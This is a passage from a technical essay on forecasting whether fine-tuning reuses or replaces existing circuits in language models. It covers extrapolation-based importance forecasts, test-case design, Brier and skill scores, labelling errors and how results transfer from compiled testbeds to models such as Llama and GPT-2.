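Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs instead of showing the model the right ones. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test in this setting. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text when the prompt had the target feature and negative text when it didn't.

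In one task the target was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after it. When the training data never separated the two features, models earned more reward on prompts that did separate them if the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets also needed more evidence against the shortcut. Here is how that worked out for three tasks, on prompts that had only the spurious feature:

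| Target feature | Ratio of MDLs (spurious ÷ target) | Share of contradicting examples needed for high reward |
|---|---|---|
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A rating of 6 or more | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 0.19 | 50% |

Results were mixed on prompts with only the target feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. More contradicting examples helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks the model didn't learn the rule. In the task about spaces, a large share of contradicting examples led to a sharp drop in reward when both features were present. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. A forecast that listed only the target rule and the shortcut as outcomes would have left out this possibility.

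They also excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training hadn't converged. That is reasonable for studying which policies successful training produces, but to score a forecast, the evaluator would have to announce the exclusion before training or count those runs as "not learned".

### Extrapolating from a very small training run

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues forecast something closer to a mechanism, namely how important each component will be after fine-tuning.

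Their method starts from attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. The researchers run the model on two inputs and multiply the difference in a component's activation by the slope of the model's output with respect to that activation. The product, E, is the component's importance. E depends on the model's weights, θ, so fine-tuning will change it.

To estimate the change, they fine-tune a copy of the model for one epoch on a random 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This gives a small change in the weights, Δθ. They then assume that full fine-tuning keeps moving the weights in the same direction, so that it ends at θ + K·Δθ for some number K. If S is the slope of E with respect to the weights, the estimate is

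E(after) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

The formula takes the average of the slopes at the two ends of the path and multiplies it by the distance. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and E = w². The weight starts at 1, the trial update raises it by 0.01, and K is 50, so the predicted final weight is 1.5. The slope of E is 2w, which is 2 at the start and 3 at the end. The estimate is 1 + ½(2 + 3) × 0.5 = 2.25, which is exactly 1.5². But if real training turned back and left the weight at 1.2, the true importance would be 1.44.

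The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that training keeps moving in the direction of the trial update. In a real model, the calculation would also need second derivatives, which take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues approximate that term by comparing the slopes before and after the trial update. Since S is the slope of E, the formula approximates E at θ + K·Δθ. An evaluator could check that approximation by building the extrapolated model and measuring its importance scores directly. Any remaining error would come from training taking a different path.

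The weak point is K, which Chen and colleagues tried only up to 100. Full fine-tuning ran for three epochs on all of the data at the full learning rate, so it made about 300 times as many updates as the trial, each perhaps 100 times as large. If every update pointed the same way, K would have to be about 30,000 to match full fine-tuning. Many updates must partly cancel, but the extrapolated model has probably still moved much less from the pretrained model than the fully fine-tuned one has.

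### What the forecast got right on Mistral-7B

Chen and colleagues ranked components using the pretrained model, the model after the trial update, and the extrapolation, then compared each ranking with the one from a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The table shows what percentage of the fine-tuned model's top 50 components each ranking included. The number in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the forecast circuit and the fine-tuned model's circuit (lower is better).

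| Task | Pretrained model | After the trial update | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the word that followed an earlier match | 22% (1.37) | 18% (1.29) | 28% (1.03) |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18% (1.57) | 22% (2.23) | 36% (1.31) |
| Indirect object identification | 20% (1.72) | 22% (1.25) | 32% (0.93) |
| Naming the next parameter in code documentation | 24% (1.31) | 22% (1.04) | 28% (1.01) |

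The extrapolation beat the better of the other two rankings on every task, by two to seven components out of 50. When the researchers ranked individual neurons instead, it reached 30% to 34%, compared with 18% to 26% for the others. All three methods easily beat chance, since a random ranking of the more than 2,000 components would share less than 2.5%.

The forecast still missed about two thirds of the top 50. The comparison doesn't include a ceiling, such as the overlap between two models fine-tuned with different random seeds, so it's hard to know how bad this result is. The measure also gives equal credit for every component in the top 50, although Chen and colleagues found that the top 10 accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect. A forecast that found those ten and missed the rest would score only 20%.

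The forecast wasn't wholly blind either, since Chen and colleagues used the fully fine-tuned model to choose the range of K. The best range depended on the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Values from 10 to 80 worked well for tasks where accuracy was near zero, such as arithmetic, while tasks the model could already do needed values below 10. A forecaster could use this pattern without seeing the final model, which gives some support for using the crude accuracy rule to predict how much will change.

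They also trained a small probe to choose K from the pretrained model's activations, and it matched or beat the average over ten sampled values when they attached it to a middle or late layer. But they trained the probe on overlap with fully fine-tuned models and don't say whether they tested it on whole tasks left out of its training, which a fair test would require.

Their main results instead test whether it helps to fine-tune the components the method picks out. In one comparison, they updated only the top 20% of neurons. On arithmetic, the method's choice of neurons gave 98.8% accuracy, against 87.2% for neurons chosen from the trial update, 55.8% for neurons chosen from the pretrained model and 43.8% for random ones. The method is evidently useful for choosing what to train. But a model that can change only the chosen neurons has to learn the task there, so these results can't show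 where the new computation would have formed under ordinary fine-tuning.

The largest problem is still that the forecast is checked against a circuit that attribution found in the fine-tuned model, and that circuit may account for little of the model's performance. In Li and Subramani's billion-parameter model, the circuit they found for indirect object identification was necessary for 50% to 70% of the model's performance until two final stages of pretraining on curated data, then for only 9% to 13%. A circuit discovery method will return a list of components in either case, so getting a list doesn't show that the model depends on those components.

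### Running the method on a known circuit

On a compiled or SIIT model, the evaluator can check Chen and colleagues' method before forecasting anything, by testing whether the importance scores at step zero pick out the known circuit. The scores may miss it because attribution relies on gradients, which are very small in SIIT models and close to zero for the letters that the compiled counter ignores. If they do miss it, the evaluator would learn nothing from the extrapolation.

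If they pass, the evaluator can turn the ranking into a forecast of reuse by adding up the predicted importance of the old circuit's components and dividing by the total. After fine-tuning, the evaluator patches and ablates the old circuit to measure how much of the answer's score comes from it, then compares that share with the forecast. This measurement doesn't depend on the same gradient approximation as the forecast, so the two are less likely to share an error.

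The starting circuit should contribute to the forecast, but in Mistral-7B it contributed little. Even for the highest-ranked components, importance in the pretrained model was at least ten times smaller than the extrapolated part. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction of the trial update matters more than the initial mechanism. The evaluator could test whether the method still finds the old components in a model known to reuse its circuit.

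A family of compiled programs would also solve the problem with K. The evaluator could choose K on some programs and freeze it before testing the others. Saving the weights during fine-tuning would show whether training continues in the direction of the trial update.

The method might work poorly on the compiled counter when the fine-tuning strings have no pattern. The trial update would mostly change the weights that a wrapper uses, whereas longer training at 10⁻² began to change the attention. The ranking also can't distinguish a wrapper from a re-aimed circuit, because both use the same components. The forecaster would need a second prediction, such as the answer on abaa after patching.

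### Whether anyone has scored such a forecast

Searches found no studies that score advance forecasts of reuse or replacement against a known circuit. The most targeted search covered papers since October 2025 and returned seven, none of which did this. That was a single search, and it could have missed a study that used different terms.

Chen and colleagues believe they were the first to predict the future state of a model's mechanisms. Their predictions had no probabilities attached, and they compared them with a discovered circuit. Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues predicted which feature a model would use, and reported correlations across runs they had already completed. Lippl and Lindsey made predictions in advance, but about test error. These studies each include part of a scored test, and the compiled counter is small enough that one researcher could probably combine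 the parts.

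## Choosing test cases and scoring the forecasts

One correct forecast could be luck, so an evaluator needs many test cases, including some where fine-tuning reuses the old circuit and some where it replaces that circuit. If fine-tuning reused the old circuit in every case, someone who always answered "reuse" would get a perfect score.

### Five ways to change the outcome

The evaluator can vary five things to produce both outcomes. The table gives example settings that might do this for the counter that starts out counting a.

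| What varies | Possible settings | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the old ability | Count a and add seven, count b, or report the last letter | Less relevance should favour replacement |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ | Higher rates are more likely to damage the old circuit |
| Training length | 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps | Longer runs give the old circuit more time to erode |
| Spare capacity | No idle heads, one or three | More room should favour a new circuit |
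| Planted pattern | One more b than a in 0% to 100% of strings | Exceptions discourage the add-one wrapper |

None of these settings guarantees an outcome, even at the extremes. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) used a parameter, β, to control how closely a second task was related to the one a network had already learned. The researchers retrained only the output layer, and accuracy on the second task rose with β. But even at β = 0, accuracy was above the 10% expected from guessing, because the network's random starting weights had preserved some of the features the second task needed.

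In a diagonal linear network, the evaluator can calculate how much pretraining will matter using Anguita and colleagues' formula, which includes c, the overall size of the weights before pretraining. If λ and γ are zero and c is 0.01, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has about 50 times the head start of an unused feature. If c is 10 instead, the two head starts are almost equal, so pretraining hardly affects the result.

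The evaluator should also check that each change had its intended effect. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026), a study of replacing part of a network's computation, tested whether earlier failures came from too little initial training. The researchers required longer initial training to lower the error in at least four of five networks. Similarly, someone who makes b more common in pretraining should confirm that the model got better at counting b.

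Some cases can't be labelled. When Li and Subramani tracked a language model through pretraining, its accuracy on three tasks stayed near chance for most of the run, so ablation could do little measurable damage. This is another reason to set the threshold for "not learned" in advance.

### Finding the boundary

A small survey can show where the outcome changes from reuse to replacement. For example, the evaluator might try four learning rates with five proportions of planted strings and three seeds per combination, for a total of 60 runs. Further runs would then test values between neighbouring settings that gave different outcomes.

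Small models make this practical. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied which of three competing circuits a three-layer transformer learns from different starting weights. The researchers trained several thousand networks from scratch in a few hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Fine-tuning a compiled counter should also take little compute.

Cases near the boundary are the most useful for comparing forecasters. Suppose two forecasters both get 30 easy cases right, but on 10 cases near the boundary one gets nine right and the other gets five. Their overall accuracies are both high, at 97.5% and 87.5%, but near the boundary the first forecaster is 90% accurate and the second is 50% accurate, no better than a coin flip.

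But the outcome exactly on the boundary may depend on the random seed. If a setting leads to reuse for 60% of seeds, no forecaster can expect to be right more than 60% of the time. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) analyses this problem for forecasts of a fine-tuned model's performance. It splits the best possible predictor's error into a part that would remain even if the predictor could watch the whole of training, and a part that shrinks as the predictor watches more. A forecaster who commits before training starts can't remove either part.

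The evaluator should therefore choose settings that are close to the boundary but where most seeds still agree, perhaps nine out of ten, and test them with new seeds. The survey runs can't be test cases, because the evaluator used their results to choose the settings. If one forecaster sees the survey, all of them should.

### Holding out whole program families

The evaluator should put each family of programs, such as counting, sorting or bracket matching, entirely in the practice set or entirely in the test set. With a random split, a model fine-tuned from counting a's to counting b's might be in the practice set and one fine-tuned from counting a's to counting c's in the test set. A forecaster could then do well on the second by remembering the first.

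As Jain and colleagues' two compiled programs showed, a rule about learning rates that fits the counter can fail on the rank program.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given the results of related experiments. They trained a classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the performance of a classifier trained on all three, depending on which area they left out. Its probabilities remained well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the hypotheses were true, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A forecaster tuned on counters might similarly give well-calibrated probabilities for sorting programs but predict poorly which circuits will survive.

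More than half of the InterpBench models that researchers compared had the same circuit as another model, so the evaluator should group programs by circuit rather than by name before dividing them into sets. One option is to split them by origin, since Gupta and colleagues took 59 programs from TracrBench and had GPT-4 write the other 26. Programs that share a circuit would still have to go into the same set, even if their origins differ.

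The test set should also show whether a forecast relies on the circuit or on the training method that produced it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* created distributed addition circuits in two ways, by equalising the gradients and by changing only the weight decay. Both kinds of network learned subtraction more slowly than every network with a concentrated circuit. If every distributed circuit in the practice set came from equalised gradients, a forecaster could learn to recognise the training method instead of the circuit.

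The forecaster's own settings should also be chosen on cases separate from the test cases. Chen and colleagues found that a trial run on 1% of the data worked much better than one on 10%, so anyone using their method should fix the size of the trial run and the extrapolation factor on the practice families. When the forecaster is a language model, information about the outcomes can leak in many ways, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The safest test family is therefore one for which nobody has published results.

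### Accuracy, the Brier score and skill

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the outcome with the higher forecast probability occurred. It doesn't reflect how confident the forecaster was, and it can be high just because one outcome is common.

The Brier score takes confidence into account. For each case, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 for reuse, 0 for replacement) from the forecast probability of reuse and squares the difference. The score is the average:

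Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts. Brier's version sums the squared differences over all possible outcomes, so with two outcomes it is twice the score used here.

Suppose that there are 40 cases, and 32 end in reuse. (All the numbers in this example are illustrations.) Someone who always gives an 80% chance of reuse has an accuracy of 80% and a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A second forecaster does better:

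| Forecast of reuse | What happened | Cases | Squared error per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Reuse | 32 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | Replacement | 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| 0.3 | Replacement | 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The squared errors sum to 3.92, so the Brier score is 3.92/40 = 0.098. The accuracy is 36/40, or 90%. The four missed replacements account for more than four fifths of the total error.

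The skill score compares a forecaster with a simple reference:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

The forecaster's skill relative to a constant forecast of 0.8 is 1 − 0.098/0.16, or about 0.39. A score of 0 means no improvement on the reference, and 1 means perfect forecasts. Relative to a constant forecast of 0.5, the same forecaster has a skill of 0.61. The constant forecast of 0.8 is the harder test because it uses the true proportion, which nobody knows in advance. An evaluator should also compare the forecaster with simple rules, such as the relevance rule.

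The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). For example, someone who thinks reuse has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7, but 0.25 by saying 0.9 and 0.30 by saying 1. Skill scores don't quite have this property if the reference comes from the cases being scored. Forecasters should know that the evaluator will rank them by Brier score.

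A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a poor Brier score. In Igoe and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three quarters of the time, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than that of a constant 0.5 forecast, mainly because the models were underconfident. Training an open model with proper scoring rules lowered the best version's Brier score to 0.177. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards also improved calibration, but this requires cases with known outcomes from outside the test set.

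Brier's original version can score forecasts with more than two outcomes. The illustrative forecast for the counter gave re-aiming a 40% chance, mixed or undetermined 30%, wrapper 20%, not learned 5%, bypass 3% and overwriting 2%. If the label turns out to be re-aiming, the score is 0.49. If it is overwriting, the score is 1.25, which is worse than the 0.83 from giving all six outcomes equal probability.

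### How much eight replacements can show

The second forecaster caught four of the eight replacements, so the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 16% to 84%. If it had caught 25 of 50, the interval would have been about 36% to 64%. Its skill was 0.39, but it would have been 0.16 with two replacements caught and 0.61 with six. Although the test has 40 cases, most of the information about skill comes from the eight replacements.

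Running more seeds doesn't solve this problem. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports 96 runs, with three seeds for each pair of task and model. The researchers treat the three seeds as related because they share a dataset and a starting model. They give a separate interval for each of the four tasks.

By a standard formula, if each setting has m seeds whose outcomes have a correlation of r, then n runs are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If the 40 cases were eight settings with five seeds each, and r was 0.9, they would be equivalent to about nine independent cases.

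Changing the pretraining seed is more informative than changing the fine-tuning seed, because it can produce a different starting circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained ten small models that differed only in their seed, and one of the seven that learned both rules didn't show the separate components found in the other six. But all ten were trained on the same task, so testing a forecaster on them can't establish whether it will succeed on another task.

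Combining families can also make a forecaster look better than it is, as the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns in its guide for weather forecasters. Suppose 90% of counters and 10% of sorting programs end in reuse, and the set contains equal numbers of each. Someone who knows only these two rates can forecast 0.9 for every counter and 0.1 for every sorter, which gives an overall skill of 0.64 but zero skill within each family. Reports should therefore give results for each family as well as overall. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting how well fine-tuned models will perform, reports its accuracy by subject area.

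### When some of the labels are wrong

The examples so far have assumed that every label is right. Suppose instead that 800 of 1,000 cases are really reuse and 200 are really replacement, and that the labelling rule mislabels 10% of each kind.

| | Labelled reuse | Labelled replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Really reuse | 720 | 80 |
| Really replacement | 20 | 180 |

The rule labels 260 cases, or 26%, as replacement, and about 31% of those labels are false. The replacement label is less reliable than the reuse label because the set has many more reuse cases to mislabel. If each outcome made up half of the set, only 10% of the replacement labels would be false.

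A perfect forecaster, one that gives reuse a probability of 1 or 0 and is always right about the mechanism, would appear to be wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases. Its Brier score would be 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.098 that the imperfect forecaster got with correct labels. Its skill would be 0.48 relative to a constant forecast of 0.74, the apparent rate of reuse. It would also appear to miss 80 of the 260 cases labelled as replacement. If it forecast 0.9 and 0.1 instead, to allow for labelling errors, its Brier score would improve to 0.09, so a forecaster would score best by predicting the label rather than the mechanism.

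This calculation assumes that the labelling errors are independent of the forecast. If the forecaster and the labelling rule both rely on gradients that miss the same components, they will make the same mistakes and the forecaster will look better than it is.

Weather forecasters usually ignore errors in their observations, and the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts this if those errors are much smaller than the expected forecast error. A labelling rule that is wrong 10% of the time makes too many errors to ignore. The evaluator can estimate the rule's error rate by running it on models whose mechanism is known by construction, such as compiled counters edited by hand to contain a re-aimed circuit or a wrapper. Even if the rule labels 30 out of 30 such models correctly, its true error rate could still be about 10%. It may also do worse on real fine-tuned models,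 which are messier.

### Mistakes and their effect on the score

Several mistakes in the design can change the apparent result, and they don't all push it in the same direction.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| Counting seeds as independent cases | The average score doesn't change, but the interval is too narrow |
| Tuning the forecaster on the generator that produces the test cases | The score looks too good |
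| Setting thresholds after seeing the results | The score usually looks too good, because the evaluator can choose the threshold that fits |
| Forcing graded outcomes into two classes | Careful forecasters look worse, and crude ones may look better |
| Labelling errors unrelated to the forecast | Good forecasters look worse |
| Labelling errors that the forecaster shares | The score looks too good |
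| Dropping runs that didn't learn the task | The score usually looks too good |

The choice of threshold can change a result completely, as it did for the InterpBench model whose accuracy after ablation was 0% or 84%, depending on the tolerance. If researchers change a rule after seeing some results, they should say so. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* calls its follow-up exploratory because the researchers chose its conditions after the main results. They still fixed the decision rules before the new runs, except for a timing test on a seed reserved for it.

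Scoring a graded outcome with a two-way label can reward the worse forecast. Suppose the old circuit supplies 52% of the answer's score in one run and 48% in another, and the evaluator labels a run "reuse" if the share is above 50%. The two runs get opposite labels, although they are nearly the same. A forecaster who predicted 50% for both was almost exactly right, but does no better than a coin flip on the labels. A forecaster who predicted 95% for the first run gets full credit for "reuse", despite being 43 points too high. The evaluator can avoid this by asking forecasters for the share itself and scoring the squared error, with the two-way label as a secondary result.

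Counting components doesn't solve the problem either. In *Circuit Condensation*, ordinary supervised fine-tuning left models with circuits about half the size of those in the unmodified model. A rule based on how many old components still matter might classify this shrinkage as replacement, even if fine-tuning had built nothing new.

### A checklist for a reported validation

Anyone reading a claim that a method can forecast fine-tuning mechanisms can ask these questions:

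1. Did the forecaster commit to probabilities before fine-tuning began?
2. Did the evaluator fix the labelling rule, the thresholds and the reasons for excluding runs before seeing any test results?
3. How many cases of the rarer outcome does the test set contain?
4. Does it include cases near the boundary, and does the study report them separately?
5. Did the evaluator hold out whole program families, grouped by circuit?
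6. Did all the forecasters see the same information and have the same number of trial runs?
7. Does the study give a Brier score, and does the forecaster beat both a constant forecast and the simple rules?
8. Do the intervals treat seeds from the same setting as related?
9. Does the forecaster still have skill within each family?
10. How often is the labelling rule wrong on models with a known mechanism, and could the forecaster share its errors?
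11. What happened to the runs that were mixed, undetermined or not learned?

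## How far the results carry over to real language models

People want forecasts of fine-tuning so that they can predict what will happen inside real language models, not inside counters. Suppose a forecaster eventually passes a fair test on models with known circuits. The argument for trusting it elsewhere would go like this:

1. The forecaster scored well on testbeds.
2. The testbeds share with language models whatever decides whether fine-tuning reuses a circuit or replaces it.
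3. So the forecaster will score well on language models.

Careful test design can establish how accurate the forecasts are on models with known circuits. That these models resemble real language models is a separate claim, and even if it is true, it doesn't quite follow that the forecasts would be as accurate on language models.

One reason is that the forecaster can start from the true circuit on a compiled model, but has to start from a discovered one on a language model. Li and Subramani's two discovery methods returned mostly different components for the same task. An evaluator can allow for this by giving the forecaster a discovered circuit on the testbed too, and using the true one only for scoring.

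The mix of replacement and reuse may also differ between the testbed and real language models. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 90% of replacements, and wrongly predicts replacement in 10% of the cases that end in reuse. If half of the testbed cases are replacements, its predictions of replacement are right 90% of the time. If fine-tuning replaces the circuit in only 5% of language model cases, that figure falls to about 32%.

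### Differences that could change the outcome

The InterpBench model for indirect object identification has 24 attention heads, while Meta's Llama-7B has 1,024. The extra heads give fine-tuning more room to build a new circuit. Larger models can also run mechanisms that smaller ones lack. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tracks a labelling task through the published pretraining checkpoints of two sizes of OLMo-2. At the first checkpoint, both sizes could already copy a repeated label. The last part of the mechanism to appear was looking up a label by its class, which the 7-billion-parameter model had learned by 630 billion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter model had still not learned after 4 trillion.

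Real language models pack overlapping features into the same components, while compiled models give every variable its own dimensions. Gupta and colleagues say their SIIT models have too few features to show much overlap. Li and Subramani intersected the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components common to all six, 14 of them whole MLPs. So if an evaluator labels outcomes by which heads and MLPs are involved, fine-tuning on almost any task will look like reuse.

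Circuits of individual neurons are much more task-specific than circuits of larger units, but they vary so much between examples that a task hardly has a single circuit for fine-tuning to reuse. Removing a task's own neuron circuit cut accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's. But the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Repeating the analysis in one model with learned features instead of neurons gave similar results.

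Redundancy makes mixed outcomes more likely. A language model may spread a task over several overlapping circuits and change how much it relies on each during fine-tuning. A compiled model has only one route to the answer, and SIIT penalises others.

Broader pretraining probably pushes in the other direction, towards reuse. A testbed has between one and five abilities, while a language model has so many that fine-tuning can often start from something close to what it needs. This makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster must say which of these abilities the model will use, whereas the a-counter has only one candidate.

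The choice of optimiser could matter too. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their compiled models with stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close variant. Because Adam's steps hardly shrink when the gradient does, it may bring components into use that plain gradient descent would leave idle. Evaluators can easily remove this difference in trained testbeds by using Adam there as well.

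Reinforcement learning is harder to match. Jain and colleagues showed their models the right answers, but developers often finish training a language model by sampling its outputs and rewarding the good ones. Someone could fine-tune the a-counter this way, rewarding it for a correct count of b. A model that almost never gives the right count would almost never earn a reward, so the result might depend on how often the old circuit happens to be right.

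### What a failure on a testbed tells us

Gupta and colleagues accept that their models are very small, with one algorithm each, and that results on them may not represent larger models. They still call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" of interpretability methods, which is confusing because the models are meant to be the easiest case. They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a model with one task, few components and no overlap won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model, which has more tasks, more components and overlap.

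Failure on InterpBench implies failure on language models only if language models are harder in every way that matters to the method. Gradients are very small in SIIT models but may be larger in language models, so gradient-based methods that did badly on InterpBench could do better on language models. Failure on InterpBench is stronger evidence against methods such as ACDC, which don't rely on gradients.

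A forecaster's poor score on the test set may also not carry over to language models, because a good test set deliberately includes cases near the boundary between reuse and replacement. If most fine-tuning of language models falls well inside the reuse region, a forecaster that does no better than chance on the boundary cases could still be right most of the time on language models, but so could someone who always answers "reuse".

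A forecaster might also fail on a compiled model because its many zero weights and near-hard attention cause problems that never arise in a language model. The evaluator can check by repeating the test on an SIIT model of the same program, whose weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary network. If the forecaster fails on both versions, the zeros are a less likely explanation.

The reply is incomplete because very small gradients are also abnormal and could affect fine-tuning. A third version, an ordinary network trained on the same task, would have normal gradients but a less certain circuit. If the forecaster fails on the compiled and SIIT versions but succeeds on this one, the construction method probably caused the failures. If it fails on all three, the construction method is unlikely to explain them.

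### Entity tracking in Llama

Studies of natural models give some idea of how similar the outcomes are, but all of them are after-the-fact analyses of circuits that the researchers had to discover.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. The prompt lists seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in Box F"), then ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers traced the answer back through the model by patching one connection at a time, and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group gathers information where the box was first mentioned. The next two work out the position of the right object and pass it to the end of the prompt, where the last group looks up the object at that position.

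They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. None of the three had been fine-tuned on the box task.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
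| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. The two arithmetic models gave nearly the same result, which suggests that LoRA and full fine-tuning don't differ much here.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism. In Goat-7B, the original circuit has a faithfulness of 0.89, but it accounts for less of the improvement than that figure suggests. The model gained 16 points of accuracy, and only 7 of them appeared when the original heads ran alone. When the researchers searched for a circuit from scratch in each arithmetic model, they found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more that did the same kinds of work. By the standard for labelling testbeds, this is reuse with substantial help from new components.

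The evidence that the mechanism stayed the same is fairly strong. Patching the heads that carry position between two prompts made the fine-tuned models name the object at the other prompt's position, as it did in Llama-7B. There is weaker evidence about where the improvement came from. Copying the final group's output from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level, but these heads write the answer, so their output already includes any improvement made earlier in the network. The circuit also covers only attention heads, and the researchers left every MLP running throughout, so some of the change may have been in the MLPs.

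In these results, as in the counting experiments, the old computation survived and kept working. But the fine-tuning task was arithmetic, and the circuit belonged to a different skill that improved as a side effect. Jain and colleagues mostly studied what happens to the circuit behind the task that fine-tuning replaces. A testbed for entity tracking would need a model with known circuits for two tasks, so that researchers could fine-tune it on one and forecast the effect on the other.

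### When the model can already do the task

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* is closer to the testbed design, because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification itself. They measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. This gap grew from 6.3 after one epoch to 26.8 after 100. They also ran the original circuit's heads alone in each fine-tuned model and compared the resulting gap with that of the circuit they found in that model. The newly added heads accounted for 2.2 points of an 11.5-point gap after three epochs, and 0.4 points of a 26.7-point gap after 100. The circuit kept gaining components, but the original ones came to produce almost all of the gap.

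Fine-tuning also strengthened the heads in the original circuit that lower the score of the right name. A forecaster who assumed that fine-tuning would weaken whatever works against the right answer would have been wrong.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on deliberately wrong data. In one version, the sentence ended with a random name that hadn't appeared in it. After three epochs, the heads that normally copy the right name could no longer copy it, and the heads that normally suppress the repeated name were suppressing both names. Retraining on correct data restored the original mechanism within very few epochs. This looks like the quick recovery of the a-count under reverse fine-tuning, although here the original circuit itself had changed, rather than just no longer determining the answer. The researchers concentrated on the heads of the original circuit, so they were more likely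 to find changes there than a new circuit elsewhere.

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested by intervention whether strengthening a model's existing components improves a skill. Using mathematical word problems, they compared a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model to find the word where the two diverged. They then searched for heads and neurons that favoured the correct word when their output was doubled, and trained only those. This raised accuracy by up to 11.4% while changing as little as 1.59% of components, with little effect on general benchmarks. The test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of problem. Strengthening existing components can therefore be enough to improve a skill, but the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning works this way.

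### When the model starts out doing badly

GPT-2 small gets indirect object identification right about 98% of the time before any fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* argues that studies using tasks like this find that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms because the model can already do the task. Its experiments use five kinds of mathematical problem that Pythia-1.4B did badly, including finding least common multiples and continuing a number sequence.

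At each checkpoint, the researchers kept the 5% of connections with the highest importance scores and compared this circuit with the previous checkpoint's. In three of the tasks, the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, connections changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers stayed nearly the same. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the connections into a new circuit.

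Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers counted changes. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so a head still counts as unchanged when nine of its ten connections change. Noise in the discovery method alone would therefore change connections more than components. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different examples would show how much of the difference is noise. In a related check, the researchers found that when the data changed, circuits were more stable in the pretrained model than in one with random weights.

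The starting circuit for addition and subtraction is also an odd one to reuse. It reproduced about 78% of the pretrained model's behaviour, but most of that behaviour was wrong answers, so its high faithfulness doesn't mean that the model already had an arithmetic circuit that fine-tuning could strengthen.

The testbeds suggest a similar relationship between starting ability and change. Grammar-trained models that could already count b usually kept doing so, while the others had to learn. But the Pythia result would be hard to label, because fine-tuning kept most of the circuit's components but formed many new connections. A known circuit would help, because the evaluator could test whether the answers still depend on the old connections instead of counting how many are left.

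### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

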